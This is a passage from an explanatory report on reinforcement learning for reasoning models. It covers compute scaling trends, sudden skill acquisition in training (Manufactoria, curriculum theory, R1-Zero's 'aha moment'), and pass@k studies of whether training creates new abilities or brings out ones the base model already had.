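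How predictable progress was depended on how the researchers measured it. The average game score poorly predicted the results of using more compute, and in Craftax a log-linear law didn't fit even the existing results. So the researchers also had the networks play the same set of levels, counted a win for whichever of two networks scored higher on each level, and converted the win rates into Elo ratings, which are used in chess. These ratings rose by about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in compute.

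A line fitted to the smaller budgets predicted the rating at ten times the compute to within about 45 points in both games. At a hundred times the compute, both networks finished about 80 points below the forecast. The largest Craftax run still scored 54.0 percent of the maximum after playing 135 billion frames of the game, compared with 20.6 percent after 4 billion frames for the previous published record. Its score was slightly below the trend, but it would have looked like a leap to anyone following only the records.

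The smooth trend in Craftax also masked a reversal in which network size did better. A larger network beat a smaller one at a low compute budget, lost at three times that budget, and won again at ten times. Zheng and colleagues think this happened because the networks first learned to fight enemies and then found that entering a dungeon earned more. In their account, the networks stopped fighting while they learned to enter the dungeon, so they didn't need the larger network's extra capacity. The smaller network did better during this period because it could play more of the game for the same compute. The success rates for fighting and for entering the dungeon fit this explanation.

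The researchers conclude that there may be no scaling law that holds for every reinforcement learning environment. This seems right, but it may matter less for current reasoning models than for game-playing networks. A language model has already learned a great deal in pre-training, and reasoning training usually mixes thousands of separate problems, so a reversal on one has little effect on the average. The risk is greater when a developer trains a model on long tasks with several sources of reward, because the model can pursue one source and neglect another, as in Craftax.

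### Why the early increases were cheap

If each tenfold increase in compute adds a similar number of points, the speed of progress depends on how quickly developers can multiply their compute. At first they could do so quickly because they were using so little. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75 percent of what its pre-training took.

From that starting point, ten times as much reinforcement learning would raise the total cost of training by only about a third. Another tenfold increase would multiply that total by nearly three and a half. Under the log-linear law, each tenfold increase would add the same number of points.

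Estimates of the starting point vary. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, from May 2025, puts the reinforcement learning for R1 at about $1 million, or 20 percent of the cost of pre-training. The 3.75 percent figure comes from DeepSeek's own report on R1-Zero, so it is probably more reliable for that model than Epoch's outside estimate. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used less than 1 percent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 0.01 percent. But both were first trained on reasoning written by other companies' models, so their figures are weak evidence of how much compute it took to develop the method.

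Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on reinforcement learning was enough to get huge gains, and that companies were working to raise their spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. OpenAI increased training compute tenfold from o1 to o3 in only about four months, and that increase was almost certainly in reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues describe a similar increase between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4.

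### The slowdown that Epoch AI expected

Epoch AI pointed out in its May 2025 article that this pace couldn't last. The largest training runs at the time used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, while R1's reinforcement learning had used about 6 × 10^23. That left room for a little over two tenfold increases. With a tenfold increase every three to five months, reinforcement learning would use as much compute as the largest training runs within seven to eleven months. After that it could grow only as fast as training compute overall, about fourfold a year.

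At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months rather than four. If the log-linear law held and nothing else changed, the same gains from additional reinforcement learning compute would then take about five times as long. Rapid progress followed by a slowdown can therefore occur even when the training curve is smooth, because developers can expand a stage of training quickly while it is cheap, but only more slowly once it becomes expensive.

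The article said that this might slow progress in capabilities, and it listed other possible obstacles, such as a shortage of suitable problems and the cost of the experiments needed to find good training methods. It also said that reasoning models might keep improving quickly, because better data and algorithms might have caused most of their gains so far.

The forecast seems to have been right about compute, and perhaps too cautious. According to xAI's own chart, Grok 4 used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training by July 2025, only two months after the forecast. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog article, reports that Cursor, which makes programming tools, used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pre-train the underlying model. The Cursor claim is second-hand, and outsiders know little about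 how OpenAI or Anthropic divide compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning.

Total spending on compute has also grown at close to the rate Epoch AI assumed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These figures include more than training, so they are only a rough guide to how fast reinforcement learning can still expand.

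The slowdown in capabilities hadn't appeared by summer 2026, when the best models were still following their earlier trend on the ECI. One likely reason is more efficient training. Epoch AI thinks developers have probably learned to get much more from each unit of reinforcement learning compute since o1 and o3, although there is little public data on this. The ECI also reflects improvements in pre-training and the use of longer answers, which could have offset slower growth in reinforcement learning.

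## Can a single skill appear suddenly during training?

A single skill can appear suddenly during training. In one controlled experiment, a small model went from solving fewer than 1 percent of a set of programming puzzles to nearly all of them, after hundreds of training steps with little visible progress. Theory suggests that such jumps happen when the next problems are much harder than the ones the model can already solve. The best-known example, the "aha moment" of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, is much weaker evidence, because the sudden change was in the model's wording.

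### From almost no solutions to almost all

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning could teach a model something it couldn't do at all. They needed a task that no model had seen, so they adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the strip of coloured tape each one carries. They turned the game into a small programming language with two kinds of working part, one that removes a colour from the front of the tape and routes the robot accordingly, and another that adds a colour to the end. The puzzles were also new and belong to DELTA, a benchmark they built to test what reinforcement learning can teach.

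The main experiment used a family of puzzles called HAS, in which the program must accept only tapes that contain a particular sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model failed these puzzles in all 128 attempts. The researchers then trained the model on 742 of these puzzles with three different rewards.

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 if the program passes every test case, otherwise 0 | No progress |
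| Share of test cases passed | Early gains that levelled off after about 100 steps, with complete solutions still below 0.01% |
| Share of test cases passed, then a switch to all or nothing | Below 1% for about 450 steps after the switch, then an abrupt rise to nearly 100% |

With the all-or-nothing reward, every attempt scored zero, so GRPO had no differences in score to learn from. Partial credit created those differences, but it also rewarded programs that were only partly right. For example, a program that rejected every robot would pass every test in which rejection was correct. Partial credit worked best as a warm-up, which made complete solutions just common enough for the model to learn from the all-or-nothing reward.

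The arithmetic in the table helps explain the long wait and the fast rise. Each training step covered 48 puzzles, with 16 attempts at each. A puzzle is useful if some attempts succeed and others fail, and the calculation assumes the model has the same chance of success on every puzzle.

| Success rate per attempt | Average number of useful puzzles per step |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.8 |
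| 1% | 7 |
| 10% | 39 |

At a success rate of 0.01 percent, the model gets one useful puzzle about every 13 steps, compared with seven per step at 1 percent. Each improvement therefore gives the model more to learn from, which speeds up the next one.

All-or-nothing scoring, which can make gradual improvement look sudden, probably doesn't explain this jump. Suppose each puzzle had ten independent test cases. A model that passed each test 63 percent of the time would solve 1 percent of the puzzles, and one that passed each test 99.5 percent of the time would solve 95 percent. Since the model solved less than 1 percent of the puzzles for about 450 steps, most of the rise from 63 to 99.5 percent would still have had to come quickly at the end, which fits the definition of sudden acquisition.

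Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking", a term other researchers introduced for something slightly different. In the original experiments, a small network memorized its training examples and only much later began to do well on new ones. The Manufactoria model failed even on its training puzzles until the jump, so the two cases may have different causes even though they look alike on a chart.

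### How general the effect is

In three further runs, performance again stayed flat for a long stretch and then rose abruptly. The researchers trained the Qwen3 model on another family of Manufactoria puzzles, called REGEX, and separately on programs that simulate bouncing balls. They also trained Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different developer, on the HAS puzzles. In the REGEX run, performance collapsed when training continued after the model had learned the task, so testing only the finished model would have missed both the gain and the loss.

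The warm-up doesn't always work. On a harder family of problems called PREPEND, the model's partial-credit score rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never produced a complete solution.

Training on easier puzzles can replace the warm-up, but only if the puzzles are the right kind. Sun and colleagues trained the model first on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on HAS. The model mastered HAS almost completely after training on REGEX, which also involves finding patterns in the tape. It made little progress after training on COMPR, which involves reading the colours as binary digits and checking whether the resulting number is large enough.

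The timing of the jump also depends on the training method. When the researchers saved successful attempts and reused them later in training, the jump came earlier, though the model then took longer to reach its final performance. Showing the model which tests its program had failed also made the jump come earlier, but made training less stable. A flat stretch of several hundred steps is therefore weak evidence that a model can't learn a task, and an experiment that stopped at step 400 would have missed the main result.

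The model could apply what it learned to some new problems but not others. In the bouncing-ball task, it had to write a program that calculates exactly where a ball will be at a given time. It could already solve a few of the easiest problems, so it needed no warm-up. It trained on the easiest level of six problem types, including rotating containers, moving containers and gravity, and its success rate on them jumped to about 70 percent near step 200.

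| Test after training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| New problems at the training level | 70–85% |
| One level harder | 50–75% |
| Two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Three levels harder | Under 10% |
| New combinations of the trained types | 60–70% |
| Problems that need a different kind of solution | Almost none |

The last row includes balls that start in special positions and so repeat the same path forever. Combining a moving container with gravity mostly means joining two pieces of code, while the problems with repeating paths require the model to notice a regularity that the training problems didn't have. The model suddenly acquired a useful skill, but not a general understanding of bouncing balls.

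### Why a gap in difficulty delays learning

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of when learning stalls and then jumps. In the task it studies, the model gets a starting state and a list of L operations, which it must apply in order. The model can already carry out any single operation almost perfectly, but it has to learn which operation on the list comes next. It earns a reward of 1 if it ends in the right state and 0 if it doesn't.

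A number called the margin, written Δ, measures how well the model has learned this. It is the probability the model gives to the correct next state minus the probability it gives to an unrelated one. Apart from a small chance of a lucky guess, the average reward is about Δ^L, the same compounding that makes small errors so costly on long tasks. The strength of the training signal is roughly proportional to

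Δ^L × (1 − Δ)

Δ^L is tiny when the model rarely reaches the right answer. The factor 1 − Δ shrinks once the model has little left to learn. The table applies the formula to problems of three lengths.

| Margin | 5 steps | 15 steps | 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.016 | 0.000015 | Practically 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.066 | 0.0070 | 0.0000087 |
| 0.90 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.00087 |
| 0.99 | 0.0095 | 0.0086 | 0.0064 |

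A model that can barely predict which operation comes next when training starts can learn to solve short problems but not long ones. Huang and colleagues prove that training on problems of a single length succeeds up to a critical length, which depends on how well the model has already learned the individual operations. Beyond twice that length, the initial training signal shrinks exponentially as problems get longer. Training on worked solutions avoids this barrier because the model gets feedback at every step.

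Mixing problem lengths can also overcome it. Suppose the training set contains 5-, 15- and 45-step problems. Once the 5-step problems have raised the margin to 0.80, the 15-step ones supply about a ninth as much signal as the 5-step ones. They become the main source of signal as the 5-step problems become too easy, and they raise the margin far enough for the 45-step problems to become useful. At a margin of 0.80, the 45-step problems supply only about 1/7,500 as much signal as the 5-step ones. Without the 15-step problems, the 5-step ones would therefore have to raise the margin well above 0.90 by themselves, while their own signal was fading.

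For simplicity, the table uses the same margin for every length. In the theory, a longer list also makes the right operation harder to pick out, which further delays success on long problems.

Huang and colleagues call the ratio between neighbouring lengths R, so R is 3 for the sequence 5, 15, 45. They measure the wait from the point where the model solves 99 percent of problems at one length to the point where it solves 1 percent at the next. If R is large, the wait is roughly proportional to d^(C − 1), where d is the number of possible states. If R is small, the wait is shorter by a factor of at least about

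d^(C² / (C + R))

If C is 6, for example, the factor is d⁴ when R is 3, but only d² when R is 12. These results are for tasks with a very large number of states, so they describe how waiting times grow but can't predict how many steps a real training run will need.

Once the model solves 1 percent of problems at a new length, it quickly reaches 99 percent, whether the ratio R is large or small. Huang and colleagues call training with small ratios a smooth relay, but the smoothness comes from the short waits between lengths.

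### Testing the theory with multiplication

The researchers first tested the theory with a small network and a task with 96 states. When they trained it on a mixture of 5-, 15- and 45-step problems, it progressed from one length to the next with only short plateaus. With a mixture of 5- and 35-step problems, it learned the short ones but stayed near zero on the long ones throughout. This confirms that a large gap between problem lengths can stall learning, but it doesn't show that a jump eventually follows.

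They also trained two language models to multiply pairs of whole numbers with the same number of digits. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached over 90 percent accuracy within 100 steps when it trained only on 3-digit or only on 4-digit numbers. When it trained only on 5-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. The 4-billion-parameter model succeeded with 4, 5 and 6 digits. The researchers then trained both models on mixtures of lengths.

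| Model | Mixture with small gaps | Mixture with large gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Every length from 3 to 9 digits | 3, 6 and 9 digits |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 4, 6 and 10 digits | 4, 10 and 18 digits |

With small gaps between problem lengths, accuracy rose in steps, with each length starting to improve soon after the one before it. With large gaps, accuracy on the next length stayed flat for a long time, and accuracy on the hardest stayed at zero. The smaller model's comparison is more convincing because both of its mixtures run from 3 to 9 digits, while the larger model's end at 10 and 18 digits, so their hardest problems aren't comparable. The smaller model's small-gap mixture devoted only a seventh of the training to 9-digit problems, compared with a third in its large-gap mixture, so more practice on the hardest problems can't explain the difference.

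*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) trained a range of base models and also found that reinforcement learning fails when training problems are too far beyond what a model can already explore.

The theory's main limitation is that it treats length as the only kind of difficulty. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that hard problems may also need rarer skills, and say they can't yet analyse planning or search. In the Manufactoria results, REGEX and COMPR were about equally hard, but only REGEX prepared the model for HAS. Developers who want steady progress therefore need intermediate problems that train the right skill, and these may be harder to find than problems of intermediate difficulty.

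### The "aha moment" of R1-Zero

DeepSeek reported that partway through training, its reasoning model R1-Zero suddenly began using the word "wait" more often while reflecting on its work. *DeepSeek-R1* calls this an "aha moment." In one example, the model was working on an algebra problem when it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then went back over its earlier steps. The paper presents this as evidence that reinforcement learning can lead a model to develop advanced strategies without being taught them.

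In DeepSeek's own data, the combined count of ten reflective words, including "mistake", "verify" and "check", rose gradually to between five and seven times its starting level. The word "wait" rose more abruptly. It was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Some of the later spikes may come from a longer answer limit introduced at step 8,200, which left more room for every word.

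Accuracy is a better test of whether the model acquired a new skill. On the MATH benchmark, R1-Zero quickly reached 90 to 95 percent accuracy on the three easiest of five difficulty levels. Its accuracy rose from about 78 to 95 percent on the fourth level and from about 55 to 90 percent on the hardest. These are large gains, but the model already solved more than half of the hardest problems at the start. The model could still have learned to solve particular problems suddenly, which averages over whole difficulty levels wouldn't reveal.

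The model could also reflect on its work before it was trained to reason at length. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. The base model already wrote words such as "aha" and "wait" and sometimes went back to check its work. R1-Zero did this more often, but answers that contained such reflection weren't necessarily more accurate.

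Liu and colleagues also found that the training formula can be part of the reason answers grow longer, a trend people often took as a sign of deeper reasoning. The version of GRPO they examined divides each answer's effect on the model by the answer's length. If two wrong answers have the same advantage of −0.58, each token gets a penalty of 0.00058 in a 1,000-token answer but 0.000058 in a 10,000-token one. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. When the researchers removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer and the model reasoned about as well as with the original formula.

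Newer evidence shows that models can gain ability during training while hardly ever writing "wait". *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 models that developers had trained by reinforcement learning from base models that hardly ever used the word. Their accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. After training, 17 of the 18 still hardly ever wrote "wait", and no similar phrase took its place. One 32-billion-parameter model rose from 10.8 to 91.4 percent while writing "wait" only four times in nearly 2.4 million tokens, though its starting score was low partly because of the prompt format.

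Models usually picked up the word "wait" from training data. OLMo-3, whose developers released its intermediate versions, used it about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after the main stage of pre-training and 4.03 times after a later stage that included examples of written-out reasoning. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate to about 12.7, so it can greatly amplify an existing behavior. Something similar may have happened with R1-Zero, since its base model already wrote "wait" occasionally.

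*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined whether changing approach partway through an answer helps. The researchers trained small Qwen and Llama models and analyzed more than a million of their answers from different points in training. The models changed approach in about 6.3 percent of answers. These changes didn't become more common with training, and they usually went with lower accuracy. A model probably changes approach more often when a problem is going badly, so the lower accuracy doesn't mean that the change does harm. When the researchers prompted a model to reconsider answers it had been uncertain about, its accuracy on the MATH problems rose by 8.4 points.

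This is only limited evidence about R1-Zero, because training in that study improved the model only slightly. The main model scored 31 percent in mathematics before training and 35 percent after, and it solved almost none of the sliding-block puzzles either time. *SRPO* (2025) found that checking and backtracking increased gradually in a run that did produce more reflection.

### How sudden gains can produce a smooth average

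Suppose a benchmark tests 100 skills with one question each, and a model always fails a question until it acquires the skill and always answers correctly afterwards. If it acquires one skill every 10 training steps, its average score rises by 1 point every 10 steps and reaches 100 percent at step 1,000. The average score follows a straight line even though accuracy on each skill jumps from 0 to 100 percent.

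The shape of the curve depends on when the model learns each skill. In the second row of the table, the model learns most of them near the middle of training, at times that follow a bell curve centred on step 500 with a standard deviation of 150 steps. In the last row, 60 skills depend on one shared ability that the model learns at step 500, and it learns the other 40 at a rate of one every 25 steps.

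| When the skills arrive | Step 200 | Step 400 | Step 480 | Step 500 | Step 600 | Step 800 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 20% | 40% | 48% | 50% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Clustered around the middle | 2% | 25% | 45% | 50% | 75% | 98% | 100% |
| 60 of them together | 8% | 16% | 19% | 80% | 84% | 92% | 100% |

The second row gives an S-shaped curve like the ones Khatri and colleagues fitted to their training runs. If each tenfold increase in compute added 25 skills, the average would follow the log-linear law instead. A model that learns entirely in jumps can therefore have an average that fits either of the usual smooth formulas.

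The average would rise fairly steadily even if the skills arrived at irregular times. If each of the 100 skills arrived at a random time during the 1,000 steps, independently of the others, the average would rise by about 5 points in a typical 50-step period. The chance of a rise of 13 points or more in any given 50-step period would be about 0.15 percent. With more skills, the curve would be even smoother.

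The average jumps when the model learns many skills at once. This can happen when the skills depend on a shared ability, as in the last row of the table. The bouncing-ball experiment seems to be a real example. The average over six types of problem jumped near step 200. All six needed code that handled collisions correctly, and Sun and colleagues think the model had just learned to write it. Scores on a narrow benchmark are more likely to jump, because its questions tend to depend on the same few skills. A change to the training set-up can also cause a jump by helping with many problems at once, as the longer answer limit did for R1-Zero.

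A broad average can also hide an important jump. If a model suddenly learns to solve the 3 hardest questions out of 100, its score rises by only 3 points, which is easy to mistake for noise. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for problems that the original model never solves. They also note that in a large mixed training set, each hard problem may appear too rarely for the model to learn it.

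The example shows that a skill can appear suddenly while the average improves smoothly, but it doesn't show that real reasoning models learn this way. The average would look just as smooth if every skill improved gradually. To distinguish the two, researchers would need results for individual problems, such as those from Khatri and colleagues' regular checks. These could show whether the number of successes in 16 attempts at a problem jumped from 0 to 16 between one check and the next, or rose gradually through 4, 8 and 12.

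## Does the training create new abilities or bring out ones the model already had?

Reasoning training mostly brings out abilities the model already had, at least in the small open models that researchers can test before and after. It makes these models reliable at problems they used to solve only occasionally. It also lets them solve some problems they almost never solved before, usually on tasks where they started out weak.

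Bringing out an existing ability can still look like a step change when a model gets only one attempt at each problem. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model working on hard graph-colouring puzzles, where linked points must have different colours. The model solved 12 percent of the puzzles in one attempt before a long course of reinforcement learning, and 96 percent afterwards. But with 2,048 attempts at each puzzle, both versions solved all of them.

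The answer affects what progress to expect next. If the training only makes solutions the base model can already produce more likely, the base model limits the gains. Developers would gain a lot at first, then improve only as fast as their base models did, which would look like a jump in level. If more training keeps producing new abilities, a lasting change in slope is easier to explain.

### Counting attempts

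Researchers usually investigate this by giving a model many attempts at each problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 15% | 92% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% | 64% |
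| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.16% | 2.5% | 9.7% |

In 256 attempts, a model will almost always solve a problem at least once if its success rate is 1 percent, but at 0.01 percent it will usually fail every time, making the problem look impossible for it. A model's coverage is the share of a benchmark's problems that it solves at least once in k attempts, where k is large.

On any single problem, the model with the higher success rate is ahead at every k. But on a whole benchmark, the order can reverse as k grows, for example if training improves a model on the easy half of the problems and makes it worse on the hard half.

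| | Easy half, per attempt | Hard half, per attempt | Benchmark pass@1 | Benchmark pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| Trained model | 80% | 0.01% | 40% | 51% |

The trained model is nearly four times as accurate on a single attempt, but it covers only about half as many problems.

### Base models that overtake

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. For mathematics, it tested Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on six benchmarks. The trained models did better when allowed only a few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9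 points ahead at 128 attempts. Even trained models that started nearly 30 points ahead on the AIME contest fell behind as the number of attempts grew. The base models could also solve almost all the AIME 2024 problems that their trained versions could.

A model given enough attempts may guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the base model's rarest correct answers. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the model produced at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of the 25 problems it solved in under 5 percent of attempts. On AIME 2024, it did so for 5 of 6 such problems, excluding one unclear case. The AIME sample is tiny, but the same pattern appeared in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

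Coverage also shrank as training went on. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, and all gave similar results. On held-out problems, the trained models' pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. So even if the base model sets the limit, these models were far below it, and training that only makes existing solutions more reliable could still produce large gains.

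The comparison can detect wider coverage when training produces it. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a small Qwen model by training it on answers R1 had written, and the resulting model scored above its base at every k. Wu and colleagues ran a more controlled test, training the same Qwen model on the same mathematics data in two ways. With one attempt per problem on Minerva, the model scored 40.8 percent after reinforcement learning and 36.0 percent after fine-tuning on worked solutions. With 256 attempts, fine-tuning was ahead, 66.9 percent to 55.2.

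Yue and colleagues go further and argue that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. They found that the base model gave the trained model's answers about the same probability as its own more typical answers. This evidence is weaker because the test covered two AIME problems and its measure, perplexity, averages over every token. Suppose a base model gives a probability of 0.9 to 990 tokens of an answer and 0.01 to the ten that matter most. The perplexity is 1.16, barely above the 1.11 it would be if all 1,000 tokens had a probability of 0.9. But the base model would make all ten crucial choices only once in 10^20 attempts.

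*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) tracked which attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, became active as small Qwen and Llama models were trained. Fine-tuning on worked solutions activated many heads, most of which stayed active. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, a few heads became active at a time and only a small set stayed active. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning mostly reuses abilities the model already has, but the evidence is indirect, because a small internal change can have a large effect on what a model does.

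### Borrowing 4 percent of the tokens

If the base model already has most of the necessary abilities, it should need only occasional help. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this on 120 AIME problems with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and a version they had trained with GRPO. They ran both models side by side on the same partial answer. The base model continued the answer as usual unless the two models disagreed on the most likely next token. At those points, about 4 percent of tokens, the researchers inserted the trained model's choice.

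All but the first and last rows of the table show the base model with some form of help.

| Who chose the tokens | Solved in one attempt | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.00% | 0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice wherever the two disagreed | 14.74% | 51% |
| Trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed | 18.44% | 90.5% |
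| Trained model alone | 19.32% | 100% |

The trained model almost always begins its answers with "Alright". Starting the base model's answers with that one word recovers a third of the gain from training. The word can't contain any mathematics, so it probably steers the base model toward a more careful kind of answer that it could already write.

The borrowed tokens influence more of the answer than the 4 percent they make up. The combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so about 250 were borrowed, and each of those affects everything the base model writes afterwards. The combined answers were also almost twice as long as the base model's own, and nearly as long as the trained model's. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the replacements they examined were ordinary changes of wording, but they couldn't reproduce the benefit with simple rules. When they made the base model write "Wait"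 at places chosen by a fixed rule, its score fell to 4.5 percent.

A simpler possible explanation is that training just makes the model favor its already likely answers more strongly. A method called power sampling does this without training. It raises the probability of every possible answer to the fourth power and rescales, so an answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. On MATH-500, an easier benchmark, this recovered 18 to 27 percent of the gain from training in three pairs of models. On AIME it gave no consistent improvement. The AIME result may slightly understate the benefit of power sampling, because 22 percent of its responses had no final answer, compared with 12 percent under normal sampling. Even so, on hard problems the training seems to have changed which choices the model favors, as well as how strongly it favors them.

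With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6 percent of the problems, the trained model 61.4 percent and the combination 67.5 percent. The combination's lead over the trained model is probably real (95 percent interval: 0.8 to 11.0 points), but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. A model can apparently make most of the useful choices without losing as much variety as the trained model did. If so, narrower coverage is partly a side effect of current methods, and a better method might avoid it.

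### Longer training and better-chosen problems

The main challenge to this account came from *ProRL* (2025), in which Nvidia researchers argued that earlier studies had stopped training too soon, and that a long enough run teaches a model to find solutions its base model can't. They kept the run stable partly by periodically updating the reference copy of the model, as DeepSeek had done with R1-Zero.

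Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on ProRL, later tested its models on 3,404 questions, with at least 1,024 attempts at each. The second version solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. Even two runs of the same model would differ on some questions, because solving a question that the model rarely gets right depends on chance. But those gains and losses would roughly balance, whereas here losses were more than three times as common as gains.

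Still, 39 of the 48 gains were outside mathematics, and the first version stayed ahead on three puzzles even at the largest number of attempts. One of these was BoxNet, a planning task about moving boxes. The starting model had also learned from R1's written answers and already solved most of the mathematics questions, which left little room for gains there.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, offer a theory of why coverage might shrink early in training and grow later. It treats each token as a choice with a reward. If the advantage is the reward minus the average reward, their formula for how strongly an update favours a choice simplifies to

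push = probability × (reward − average reward)

Suppose a model has three options. One always fails, a familiar one succeeds 70 percent of the time and a rare one always succeeds.

| | Bad option | Familiar option | Rare option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early probability | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| Early push | −0.170 | +0.163 | +0.007 |
| Later probability | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| Later push | 0 | −0.003 | +0.003 |

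Early on, training reinforces the familiar option more than 20 times as strongly as the rare one, even though the rare one is better. Once the bad option is gone, the familiar option is slightly worse than average, and the model starts to shift from it to the rare one.

Long training can widen coverage this way, but only if the rare option survives the early stage and succeeds clearly more often than the familiar one. If both succeeded every time, training would have no reason to favour the rare one. Wu and colleagues also found the opposite order on two benchmarks, AIME 2025 and Minerva, where coverage grew partway through training and then fell below its starting level.

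Choosing the training problems more carefully may work better than training for longer. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find the ones at the edge of its ability. They had a stronger model write worked solutions to between 20 and 43 of these, fine-tuned the original model on those solutions, applied ordinary GRPO, and repeated the whole process twice. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

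It isn't clear how much of this to credit to reinforcement learning. The worked solutions are a small amount of distillation, which can widen coverage by itself, and the study didn't test a model trained only on those solutions. The starting scores are also strangely low. Qwen3-8B solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt, whereas the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model that Zhang and colleagues tested solved about 20 percent of the problems from four years of the contest. Something about the set-up, such as the prompt or a limit on answer length, may have lowered the models' scores, and training may have helped them cope with it.

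### How the same training can widen and narrow coverage

Cheng and colleagues found both effects in a Qwen3 model they trained only on mathematics. On most mathematics benchmarks, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. But on BoxNet, which is not a mathematics benchmark, pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 percent. A Gemma model trained on the same problems also increased its coverage on BoxNet, but its pass@1 fell, so a change in pass@1 does not reliably show whether coverage rose or fell.

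The training data mattered too. Coverage on CodeContests, a programming benchmark, moved in opposite directions for this model and the one also trained on programming.

Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 answers from the Qwen base model and 16 from the trained model on each of 240 questions, then had a language model identify the strategy behind each answer. The base model used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question, and the trained model used 2.66. However, 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

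On one programming question, for example, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, a faster method that repeatedly halves the search range. But the base model had used binary search on another question in the study, so the difference was in when the model used it.

The 12.7 percent figure therefore doesn't mean training invented that many strategies. If the base model uses a strategy 5 percent of the time, that strategy would be missing from 44 percent of 16-answer samples. A second sample from the base model would also include some "new" strategies, and the trained model's figure means little until you know how many.

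Cheng and colleagues' theory explains how a change in preferences could produce both results. Training favours strategies that work on many of the training problems, and this preference carries over to questions that the model represents in a similar way. Suppose the only strategy that works on a BoxNet puzzle is one the base model tries 0.01 percent of the time. If training raises that to 1 percent, pass@1024 rises from 9.7 percent to nearly 100 percent without the model learning anything new. If training moves the model away from a strategy that another puzzle needs, pass@1024 on that puzzle falls. The proof shows that new strategies aren't necessary for wider coverage, but because it ignores mistakes in carrying out a strategy, it can't rule out new ones in any real case.

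This also explains why coverage tends to grow most on tasks where the base model rarely succeeds, since training can raise many low success rates there and the model has few solved problems to lose. On familiar mathematics, the base model solves almost every problem given enough attempts, so coverage has little room to rise but can still fall.

### What success and failure can prove

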